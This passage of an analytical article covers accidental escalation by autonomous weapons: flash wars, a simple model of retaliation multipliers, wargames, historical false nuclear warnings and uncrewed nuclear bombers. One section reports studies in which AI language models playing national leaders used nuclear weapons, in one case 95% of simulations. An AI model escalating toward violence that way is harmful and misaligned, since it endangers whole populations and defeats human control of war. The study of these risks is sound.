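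Scharre helped to popularise the phrase "flash war", which he used as the title of a 2016 talk in Geneva and of one part of his book *Army of None* (2018). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines a flash war much as above, as a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks that starts with an error in automated defences and moves too quickly for people to step in.

### Altmann and Sauer's argument

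In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made one of the fullest early arguments that automated systems reacting to one another could start a war by accident. Their argument starts with the advantage of speed. A remote operator's link adds a delay, so a drone that waits for orders may lose to one that doesn't. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines decide to kill only where events moved faster than people could react. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate such decisions might force the United States to reconsider.

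Ship defence already happens at speeds that can leave too little time for human approval. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. If a sailor had to approve each burst, the gun could fire too late to stop a missile.

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two countries keep swarms of armed drones close together. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start an exchange of fire. During the Cold War, officers who received false warnings of a missile attack had perhaps 10 to 30 minutes to check them. No authority can halt both states' systems the way a stock exchange authority can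 halt trading for everyone.

Their argument applies only when both sides have such weapons, as they acknowledge. It is also much stronger for a swarm shielding a crewed fleet than for an expendable swarm.

A US commission on artificial intelligence, quoted by the Arms Control Association, supported autonomous weapons in general but warned that their "unchecked global use" could cause unintended escalation. The commission's 756-page report devoted four pages to reducing that risk.

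### A model of two reactions

Altmann and Sauer also describe a pricing accident whose mechanism is easier to see. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, to be slightly cheaper. The competitor's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, probably because the competitor had no copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order.

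Each rule made sense for the seller who used it. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 a day, enough to take a $50 book past $23 million in 55 days. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers noticed.

Weapons that answer attacks could follow the same arithmetic. If country A answers every attack with one *a* times as strong, and country B answers with one *b* times as strong, each round of one reply per side multiplies the strength of the fighting by *a* × *b*. After *n* rounds, an attack of strength 1 has led to one of strength (*ab*)^*n*. The fighting grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. This table uses invented multiples and assumes that one of A's weapons attacks first by mistake.

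| A's multiple | B's multiple | Growth per round | Strength after five rounds | All attacks added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.32 | 4.0 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 5 |

The last column comes from the formula (1 + *b*)/(1 − *ab*), which holds only when the fighting fades. With multiples of 1.2 and 0.8 it fades, but so slowly that the two sides together deliver 45 times the force of the original mistake. For a pair of rules to be safe, the product of their multiples must therefore be well below 1.

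How the software rounds also matters, because a submarine can only fire whole torpedoes. Suppose A's multiple is 1.2 and B's is 0.8. If B's program rounds down, the exchange ends after A's first torpedo, because 0.8 becomes zero. If both programs round up, the exchange grows until A fires five torpedoes and B fires four in every round. A programmer might choose how to round without knowing that the choice affects the risk of war.

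Overestimating damage has the same effect as replying with a larger multiple. If both sides try to reply with equal force but each overestimates the attack it suffered by 15%, the force grows by a factor of 1.15 × 1.15, or about 1.32, per round. People make this kind of error too. In a 2003 experiment by the neuroscientist Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues, pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers and tried to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by more than a third with each turn.

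### Rules that are safe apart

Neither country can calculate *ab*, because each knows only its own multiple. A's multiple of 1.2 is safe only if B's is below 0.83. Suppose both countries run simulations that assume the enemy will answer with a multiple of 0.8. A gets a growth factor of 0.96 per round and B gets 0.88, so both conclude that their rules are stable. But B's actual multiple is 1.1, so the growth factor is 1.32 when the real systems meet.

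*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the general point that automated weapons can interact in unexpected ways and create feedback loops, which tests of one system alone would not reveal. Countries could avoid this by exchanging their systems' rules, but an enemy could then exploit those rules, as it could any known conditions for weapon release. Each software update might also change how the systems interact.

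Rules about movement can clash in the same way. A's navy might require its vehicles to approach within 3 km of an unknown contact before classifying it, as a precaution against mistakes. B's navy might treat any contact that comes within 4 km at more than eight knots as an attacker. If A's vehicle approaches B's at that speed to classify it, it meets B's condition for firing.

In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot radar tracked an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar. It is reasonable for a radar to track unidentified aircraft, and for a pilot to treat a tracking radar as a threat. The pilot, rather than an automated system, decided to fire, and the exchange stopped there because the radar and the aircraft were on the same side.

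### RAND's wargame

RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, to explore whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate just as fast. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong described a future in which China dominates the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four countries have artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons.

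The players adjusted their systems' level of autonomy during the conflict to show resolve. But raising the level also let the machines make more decisions, so a player who only wanted to look determined gave up some control. In Thomas Schelling's example of a game of chicken, a driver throws away his steering wheel to show resolve too, but he knows exactly what control he is giving up.

The machines then escalated in ways that the players had not expected and could not manage, and RAND attributes this inadvertent escalation to the machines' speed. The fighting grew until it killed people, though the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only one another while people hardly noticed. Wong said of the deaths, "It was a different game after that." Lin-Greenberg's teams also responded far more harshly once a crew had died.

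RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to stop. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government might reduce its attacks to make room for talks, and software written to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking harder. Laird also expects leaders who face very fast weapons to fear a sudden, crippling blow and consider striking first, which could happen even if no machine had made a mistake.

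Wong and colleagues call the study exploratory and recommend more games with other scenarios. Every side in the game had autonomous weapons, so the study offers no comparison with the same crisis fought by people alone. The designers and umpires of any such game decide how the imaginary machines behave, so the escalation partly reflects their assumptions. The game is useful mainly for revealing a link between showing resolve and losing control, which the players produced themselves.

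### Tests with people and with AI players

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims about flash wars rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody has properly tested them. CSIS ran two exercises in 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a nuclear-armed country, Green, whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups, gave one an estimate of how far Purple had built artificial intelligence into its forces, and told the other that this was unknown.

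In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 that included diplomatic, economic and military steps. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response. Purple then attacked in stages that CSIS had scripted. Players who did not know Purple's capabilities made more diplomatic approaches. Some players worried that automated warning systems might misread extra reconnaissance flights as preparations for war.

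This is fair evidence that experienced officials don't become reckless just because a rival has advanced software. But with 29 players, only a large difference would have shown up. People also made every decision for Green, so the exercise could not test what happens when two automated systems react to each other before anyone has met to discuss the situation.

CSIS argues that some person will almost certainly remain involved, since no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. A flash war could still start, because a leader could keep every strategic decision but allow a ship or an escort drone to return fire automatically.

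In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI models play both sides of a nuclear crisis. They report that the models found ways to avoid war when they set their own aims, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons once the analysts gave that side an explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms.

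League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell what caused the difference. Earlier work by Kenneth Payne, which gave its AI players a fixed menu of moves, found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. All these games test language models as national leaders, which is a very different job from deciding when to launch a torpedo. But they suggest that a system's instructions can matter as much as the technology, as the multiples do in the simple model.

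### Automated red lines

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways nearly everyone might die, presented as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts. In one scenario, robots make countries less dependent on trade, and millions of drones guard disputed borders. Human operators command the drones at first, but governments later give almost all control to software because it coordinates large fleets better.

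Leaders who want to look tough during negotiations then tighten their defence policies and program them into the drones as "red lines". If a foreign force crosses a line, the drones attack immediately. The policies cover few situations at first, but the counterattacks they order are disproportionate. Each counterattack crosses a more important line on the other side and triggers a larger response. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home. The clashes multiply and become a world war, and the drones keep fighting as the people die.

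The early steps are believable, and they explain why the multiples might rise over time. RAND's players also used autonomy settings to show resolve, unprompted. The ending is much harder to believe, because it requires machines that keep fighting after the societies that made them have collapsed, and governments that would rather lose their populations than end a failing policy. Critch and Tsimerman classify the result as intentional killing by states, because the states meant their drones to attack. It could still be an accidental war in the sense used here if the first crossing was a mistake.

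### Slow torpedoes and small magazines

Unlike the near-instant, unlimited messages that trading programs exchange, weapons take time to arrive, and a craft can carry only so many. These limits should slow a flash war, but they work differently underwater and in the air.

In a hypothetical encounter, two uncrewed submarines are 10 km apart and carry four torpedoes each. To decide how many to fire back, one multiplies the number just fired at it by 1.2 and the other by 1.1, and both round up. A 50-knot torpedo needs about six and a half minutes to cross the gap, but the sound of its launch crosses in seven seconds. If each vehicle can hear a launch at that distance and takes another 20 seconds to reply, A's vehicle fires one torpedo, B's answers with two, A's fires its last three and B's fires its last two. Both have run out after about 80 seconds, when the first torpedo has covered only 2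 km.

The torpedo's slow speed therefore delays the damage but not the exchange of fire. The remaining five minutes could still be useful, because many heavy torpedoes trail a wire that lets the firing vessel steer them or shut them down. Engineers could program the vehicle to recheck its evidence during that time. Officers at headquarters could do nothing, because a submerged vehicle cannot quickly report that it has fired.

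The fighting would not then spread easily, because another vehicle 100 km away would need about 11 hours to arrive at five knots. In its account of a wargame called Aquatic Tiger, the Atlantic Council notes that long-range uncrewed submarines are slow and that their limited communications prevent commanders from sending them new orders quickly. An underwater exchange would probably end where it started, unless commanders had authorized vehicles to fire when they detected distant explosions. Sound travels 100 km underwater in 67 seconds, so such a rule could lead vehicles across a whole sea to fire within minutes.

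In the air, a missile that averages 800 metres a second covers 30 km in less than 40 seconds. A data link can alert a jet 100 km away to the attack almost at once, and the jet can join the fight in under seven minutes. The same link could carry an order to stop, if nobody is jamming it. But if that order took almost five minutes, as it did aboard the *Gettysburg*, several more aircraft could already have joined the fight.

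The need to rearm strongly limits how quickly aircraft can escalate a conflict. A combat jet carries only a few missiles and has to land for more, and people on the ground then decide whether to rearm it. This forces a pause that may last an hour or longer, during which two governments could talk.

Limited stocks do less to restrain fighting when a country launches cheap drones in large numbers. If the first salvo is a single weapon and each salvo is 1.32 times as large as the one before, a stock of ten runs out during the sixth salvo and a stock of 1,000 during the twenty-first. At one salvo a minute, the larger stock lasts about 20 minutes, and the last two salvos contain nearly 200 drones each. Large stocks therefore make a flash war only a little longer but far more destructive.

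### Whether commanders could stop it

In the simple model, one country can end the fighting without the other's agreement. If A stops responding, its multiple and the product both become zero, whatever B's multiple is. A has to absorb one last attack, which may be larger than the mistake that started the fighting, and its leaders may find that hard to defend in public. Even so, A's ability to stop weakens Altmann and Sauer's comparison with stock exchanges, because purely reactive fighting can end without an authority above both sides.

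However, A's commanders must be able to communicate with their weapons. They can usually reach an aircraft, but a submerged vehicle will not receive the order, so its designers would have to build a limit into its release conditions before it sailed. The model also assumes that B's weapons only react. If their software looks for opportunities, as Laird fears, A's restraint might make things worse. Governments could agree on enforced pauses beforehand, though they would have to trust each other's software to carry them out.

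Leaders may also refuse to take the risk. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects senior American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the danger of escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that automation could give leaders more time as well as less, for example by keeping military communications working under attack. Both arguments are plausible in a slow crisis, but they are less reassuring when a fleet expects missiles within the hour, because its commanders might switch on every automatic defence they have.

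In the invented chain of steps from an accident to a war, automatic replies would raise the risk by the largest factor in calm conditions. The annual risk in those conditions is only 0.15%, partly because officials often believe that a deadly incident was an accident and wait for an explanation. Software that answers every lethal attack skips both steps. With the other values unchanged, the risk rises tenfold to 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. Under crisis conditions, it less than doubles, from 4.9% to 9%, because people in a crisis were already likely to retaliate quickly. These figures assume that a machine's reply is as likely to lead to war as one a government has chosen. That may be too pessimistic, since two governments could each disown what their machines had done.

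### The Black Sea boat clash

On 12 September 2026 Ukraine's navy announced that one of its uncrewed boats had destroyed a Russian one in the Black Sea. According to *The first USV duel* (2026), in the defence magazine Warsight, a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 with a 12.7 mm machine gun sank an improved version of Russia's Orcan. Warsight calls this the first fight between uncrewed surface vessels and the start of an era of robotic warfare at sea. The details come from the Ukrainian navy, which also published the video of the fight.

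Warsight does not describe how either side controlled its boat. The gun was on a Protector mount, which lets an operator aim and fire through a camera from a safe place, so a person may well have fired it. The Russian boat may also have had a remote operator. If people were operating both boats, they were fighting each other remotely and at human speed.

Ukraine also did not report that the Russian boat had fired back. A flash war needs at least one automatic reply that sets off another, and this account contains no reply. The clash does show that uncrewed craft from opposing navies now meet at sea and that one can sink the other. It provides no evidence about how a government at peace would respond, because Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than four years.

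## Strategic bombers and uncrewed aircraft near nuclear forces

A combat jet has to land to reload its missiles, which gives two governments time to talk. Strategic bombers, the long-range aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons to another continent, allow more time before an attack. An intercontinental missile flies from Russia to the United States in about 30 minutes, and nobody can call it back. A bomber takes many hours and can turn back during most of the flight, so a government can launch its bombers before it is sure that a warning is real.

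Bombers are easier to watch than missiles in silos, which look much the same whether or not their crews are about to launch them. Satellites can photograph bombers on an airfield, and a government that wants to look determined can move them where its rival will notice. But the rival may mistake the movement for the start of an attack.

### Positive control

In the late 1950s the US Air Force feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. Its chief of staff described a remedy in 1958, in a memo that the State Department later published as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. The bombers would take off on warning but attack only if a further order reached them. He called this "Fail Safe", and it is also known as positive control. It had four steps:

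1. Sensors report a possible attack, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, orders its alert crews to take off.
2. Each crew flies towards its target, but only as far as a point on the route fixed before take-off.
3. The crew listens for a "go" order. If no valid order has arrived by that point, the crew flies home.
4. If an order arrives, the crew checks its codes against top-secret material carried on board, as the former B-52 pilot Lacklen, in *Nuclear War*, recalls. Several crew members must then act together to release a weapon.

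The "go" order is a release condition with a safe default, because a bomber that did not receive the order returned home. The submarine in the strait, by contrast, kept using its last known alert level when it received no messages.

In tests, the attack order reached 95% of the aircraft. At that rate, about five of every 100 bombers would turn back by mistake in a real war. If bombers instead attacked unless recalled, the same radio failures would leave about five of every 100 flying on to their targets after a false alarm. If the failures were independent, the chance that all 100 crews would hear the recall would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

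The chief of staff claimed that launching bombers on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk", which was too optimistic. Positive control keeps bombers from attacking when no order arrives, but it does not protect against a false order, such as the one SAC accidentally sends its bombers in the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962). The procedure also depended on the crew following it. Burr (2010), of the National Security Archive, cites former Air Force pilot Don Clawson, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic interlock to stop its crew from arming and dropping weapons. Looking back, Clawson was amazed by the "total reliance on the B-52 combat crew force's integrity".

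SAC also began to keep some bombers in the air at all times. In the first trial, from September to December 1958, B-52s flew in relays from Maine over Canada and Greenland, and President Eisenhower let them carry nuclear weapons from mid-October. Headquarters sent the crews frequent test messages that needed no answer. A crew that had just heard one knew its radio was working, so if it heard no "go" order, it could conclude that none had been sent. Submerged vehicles rarely have such confirmation that they can receive orders.

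### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, attributes the false alarm to an operator who mistakenly fed a test tape into the live warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) leaves it less certain how the test data got there, and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard.

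Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that a military assistant woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski asked for confirmation that Strategic Air Command was launching its bombers, a step the government could still reverse. A minute before he planned to call President Carter, he learned in a third call that other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

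At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, they showed more. NORAD told SAC that it had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, while a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles. SAC's duty controller ordered the crews of about 100 B-52s to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Officers at the three command posts conferred and noticed that their displays did not match and followed no logical pattern. They cancelled the alert three minutes and 12 seconds after it began.

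Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a communications computer. To test its links, the computer constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros, and the system lacked the standard checks that would have caught the error. NORAD left the equipment running to see whether the fault would recur, and it did on 6 June. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that some bomber crews again ran to their aircraft and started their engines.

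A crew can shut down its engines, so these alerts did little harm by themselves. The greater danger was that Soviet forces might see the bombers preparing and raise their own readiness, which American sensors would then detect. Borning treats the two countries' forces as one tightly coupled system for this reason. Pentagon officials said they had seen no rise in Soviet readiness on 3 June. But an assistant defense secretary said "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked him about the danger of a chain reaction.

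Strategic Air Command could recall its own crews but could not make Soviet commanders stand down. Sagan argued that American officers might also have gone further, perhaps launching the bombers, if relations with Moscow had been worse or a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm.

### A bear at Duluth

During the Cuban missile crisis, late on 25 October 1962, a guard at the Duluth air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence. The sabotage alarm went out to other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed F-106A interceptors and started the engines. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*, citing Sagan, reports that commanders had told the pilots there would be no practice drills at that alert level, so they believed a war had begun. The rule was presumably meant to prevent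 confusion, but it led the pilots to rule out a drill, the most likely innocent explanation for the alarm.

A black bear on a fence in Duluth, Minnesota, set off a false attack alarm at Volk Field. Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* reports that a commander there called Duluth to check whether the attack was real. NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* adds that a commander drove onto the runway to stop the aircraft from taking off.

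These interceptors were meant to attack other aircraft, not bomb the Soviet Union. They might have fired a nuclear weapon at an unexpected aircraft over North America, possibly one of SAC's own bombers. The phone call was a good safeguard because it reached someone outside the faulty alarm circuit. Blocking the runway would have stopped an uncrewed aircraft just as well.

### The crash at Thule

SAC also used its airborne bombers to watch a warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the base, the crew circling above could report whether the cause was a technical fault or a nuclear attack, as *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland* (2026) explains. On 21 January 1968, cushions stowed over a heating vent caught fire aboard the B-52 on this mission. Six of the seven crew members survived. The empty bomber flew on, turned round and crashed on sea ice about 12 km from the base.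 The conventional explosives in its four thermonuclear bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

If the bomber had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, whose crew was meant to explain why the radar had gone silent. Thule also had a bomb alarm, which reported nuclear explosions by cable. Wentworth says a friend, now dead, recalled that the bomber narrowly missed the building the cable ran through. This account is second-hand, and because the bomber crashed 12 km away, it can only refer to the bomber's path over the base.

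Even so, one accident could have cut off all three sources of information. SAC had the same problem as the submarine whose two checks relied on one classifier. The timing was also fortunate, because the crash came two days before North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* and a real crisis began. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* dates the end of the American airborne alert to the day after the crash.

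### Bombers without crews

After its crew bailed out, the B-52 flew on over Thule for a few minutes with nuclear weapons aboard. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, considers why a country might choose to build an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

The main advantage of an uncrewed bomber would be endurance. By 2019, the longest B-2 missions had lasted about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80. If a bomber patrols six hours from its base, a 40-hour flight leaves 28 hours on patrol and an 80-hour flight leaves 68. Covering a week would therefore take six of the shorter flights or about two and a half of the longer ones. Bombers in the air are much harder to destroy in a surprise attack, and a government confident that some will survive has less reason to rush a decision when it receives warning of an attack.

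Some poorer nuclear states might also see uncrewed bombers as a cheaper way to reach distant targets, although cheap aircraft would probably be easier to shoot down. A regime that fears a coup might like needing fewer trusted people. Removing the crew would also prevent some accidents, such as the fire at Thule, which started because crew members had brought cushions aboard and turned up the cabin heat.

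Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green consider uncrewed nuclear bombers dangerous. A missile stays under guard until someone launches it, but an uncrewed bomber would carry its weapons on patrol with nobody aboard to control them physically. Programming the bomber to return after losing contact would help, but would not always work. In 2011 a stealthy American RQ-170 drone came down in Iran, and Iran gained its technology. If a nuclear bomber were lost in a similar way, another country could gain its weapons as well.

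Hackers might get into an uncrewed bomber through its radio link or through software that technicians load on the ground. A crew could disconnect a compromised system, but an uncrewed bomber has nobody aboard to do it. In the worst case, which the three researchers think less likely, a third party could take control of the bomber and use it to start a war between two other countries. Engineers could cut the radio link to make this harder, but headquarters would then be unable to recall the aircraft.

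Positive control would limit part of this danger. If the software required a valid code before the aircraft could proceed, an aircraft that lost its link on patrol would return. It might follow this rule more reliably than a crew, since no one aboard could decide to attack without an order. But electronic locks can also prevent a crew from attacking without an order, so this is a weak reason to remove the crew.

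The ability to recall a bomber matters most after the "go" order. A bomber without a communications link would continue its attack even if the two governments had agreed to stop. Russia's nuclear torpedo Poseidon is an extreme case. At its reported speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to get from the Denmark Strait, off Greenland, to New York. If Russia cannot recall the torpedo, Russian leaders could spend more than a day negotiating peace while it was still heading for its target.

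Software would also have difficulty detecting a mistaken order that carried the right code. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles with the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction to his superiors. He was right, though someone else who judged the odds the same way might have chosen differently. A bomber crew would have several hours to notice signs that the order was a mistake.

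A crew also makes a threat more believable. Military Times describes a second scenario from Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which a hostile state had tested an intercontinental missile and players had to plan a show of force. Players could send a B-2 or an uncrewed bomber with similar abilities. Some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked for both. Lin-Greenberg gave no totals, so this is only a hint that governments may keep crews in bombers for signalling.

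### What governments have said

The clearest American statements about uncrewed nuclear bombers date from the 2010s. In a 2013 report, the Air Force doubted that nuclear strikes by uncrewed aircraft would be feasible without new safeguards, and left open whether it would consider such strikes even with them. The B-21, the new American bomber, was reportedly designed to be able to fly without a crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the command responsible for bombers, said that the Air Force planned to fly it with a crew, and added, "I like the man in the loop".

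Later promises have concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons, not whether anyone is aboard the aircraft. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could honour both commitments with an uncrewed bomber, as long as a person sent the "go" order.

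Russia was not part of the 2024 statement. In 2012 a Russian air force general said the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, and Poseidon suggests that Russian leaders do not object in principle to nuclear weapons that travel alone for days. China's view of uncrewed bombers is harder to establish. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect countries to accept more automation when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. They cite research from 2018 in which Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, so China may have more reason than the United States to consider such aircraft.

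### Conventional aircraft near nuclear forces

An uncrewed aircraft could cause a nuclear crisis without carrying nuclear weapons. If several autonomous strike aircraft approached an airfield that houses both fighters and nuclear bombers, the defender could mistake an attack on the fighters for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. An aircraft that homes in on radar signals, such as the Harpy, might also attack a radar that warns of nuclear missiles by mistake if its target library or search area were wrong. Losing that radar would reduce the other side's ability to detect incoming missiles and give its government reason to expect a more serious attack.

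Unrelated events can seem more alarming when they coincide. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. According to Borning, General Andrew Goodpaster feared that these events might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The supposed jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Uncrewed aircraft would add contacts that nobody could question by radio.

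Computers can reinforce such fears. The Soviet Union built a program called VRYAN to compare its strength with America's and warn its leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's results made the leaders more afraid. These fears peaked in 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO exercise, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some of its forces.

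Uncrewed aircraft probably could not disarm a nuclear state. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* replies that an attacker would have to track every mobile missile launcher at once, despite decoys and jamming, and hit them all before any could fire or hide. Because a single surviving weapon could destroy a city, such an attack looks irrational, but leaders who wrongly believe it could disarm them may still raise their alert level or let field commanders launch without asking.

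The threshold formula *F*/(*F* + *M*) shows why the survivability of nuclear weapons matters. *F* is the harm from starting a nuclear war over a misunderstanding, and *M* is the harm from waiting if the attack is real. A country that would keep most of its weapons after an attack loses little by waiting, so its leaders should need near certainty before they launch. If all its weapons sit on two airfields, *M* is much larger and the threshold is lower.

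### The drone attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks inside Russia. The service, which had prepared the operation for a year and a half, named four target bases: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the Arctic, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo closer to Moscow.

Estimates of the damage from Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb varied widely. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* cites American officials who spoke to Reuters. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects analysts' counts from satellite images and drone footage. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, combines images with foreign officials' statements.

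| Source of the estimate | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 damaged or destroyed |
| American officials | About 20 hit, of which 10 or 11 destroyed |
| The Insider | 15 destroyed in satellite images, up to 23 in drone footage |
| Liang | 12 destroyed: seven Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers, and an An-12 transport |

The independent counts of destroyed aircraft are fairly close to one another and well below Ukraine's figure, which also includes damaged aircraft. The exaggeration probably did not mislead Russian leaders, who could check with their own bases. But in a faster crisis, with communications down, a claim that 41 bombers had been destroyed might be the first news to reach them.

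Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It called the attacks terrorism and confirmed some damage and arrests, according to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers*. On 6 June it fired a large salvo of missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities, and its defence ministry described the strikes as retaliation.

In *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, Starchak (2025) gives two reasons for this restraint. First, Russia had long used the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made them ordinary military targets in practice. Janes (2025) describes footage of a drone flying beneath a Tu-95MS that had a Kh-101 cruise missile under its wing. Second, bombers make up only 12 to 13% of Russia's nuclear launchers, so losing seven Tu-95MS hardly affected its ability to retaliate. Starchak puts the fleet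 at 47 to 58 Tu-95MS and 13 to 15 Tu-160 bombers, so those seven were roughly a tenth of Russia's strategic bombers but less than 2% of its nuclear launchers.

One attack is too little evidence for Starchak's broad conclusion that attacking these aircraft no longer risks a nuclear reply. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders did not have to wonder whether the drones were clearing the way for a nuclear strike. The two countries were already at war, and Ukraine claimed responsibility at once. None of these conditions would hold if American drones flew over a Chinese bomber base during a crisis. The Ukrainian attack was also deliberate, so it tests how a nuclear state interprets an attack on its bombers but not whether that state would believe an attack was a mistake.

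Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. The attack also did not meet this condition, because the drones that hit the bombers took off inside Russia. A large swarm of conventional drones crossing the border would come closer to meeting it, even if the attacker intended to hit only air defences.

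Russia's options for protecting the bombers have drawbacks. Starchak reports that only four airfields were suitable as permanent bases, and that officials had talked about shelters since 2022 without building them. Keeping the bombers in the air wears out aircraft and crews. Holding them ready for immediate take-off requires reliable early warning, but Russia has few warning satellites and no radars abroad. The US Air Force faced much the same problem in 1958. A country that solves it by launching bombers on warning will also launch them on false alarms.

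Starchak also asks how a government would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. If an uncrewed aircraft attacked a bomber base by mistake, its owner might say nothing for hours because it did not yet know the aircraft was its own.

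## Missile submarines and the uncrewed craft that could threaten them

A ballistic missile submarine is a nuclear-powered vessel, up to 170 metres long, that can launch long-range nuclear missiles while submerged. Its main defence is staying hidden. Once it dives, it is much harder to find than the Russian bombers that Ukraine's planners could locate in satellite photographs. According to the Naval Submarine League, these submarines will soon carry nearly 70% of America's strategic nuclear deterrent.

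### Why hidden submarines have a steadying effect

A country's second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons it expects to survive an attack and strike back. One American missile submarine can carry about 90 warheads. An enemy that destroyed every American bomber and silo but missed one submarine could still lose dozens of cities, so it has a strong reason not to attack. The submarine's owner can also wait when a warning comes in without losing its ability to retaliate.

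Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50% chance of sinking each one before it can launch. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine survives 97% of the time. Britain usually has only one at sea, so its figure would be 50%. Assuming independence overstates the larger force's chances, because a new sensor that found one submarine would probably find others of the same class.

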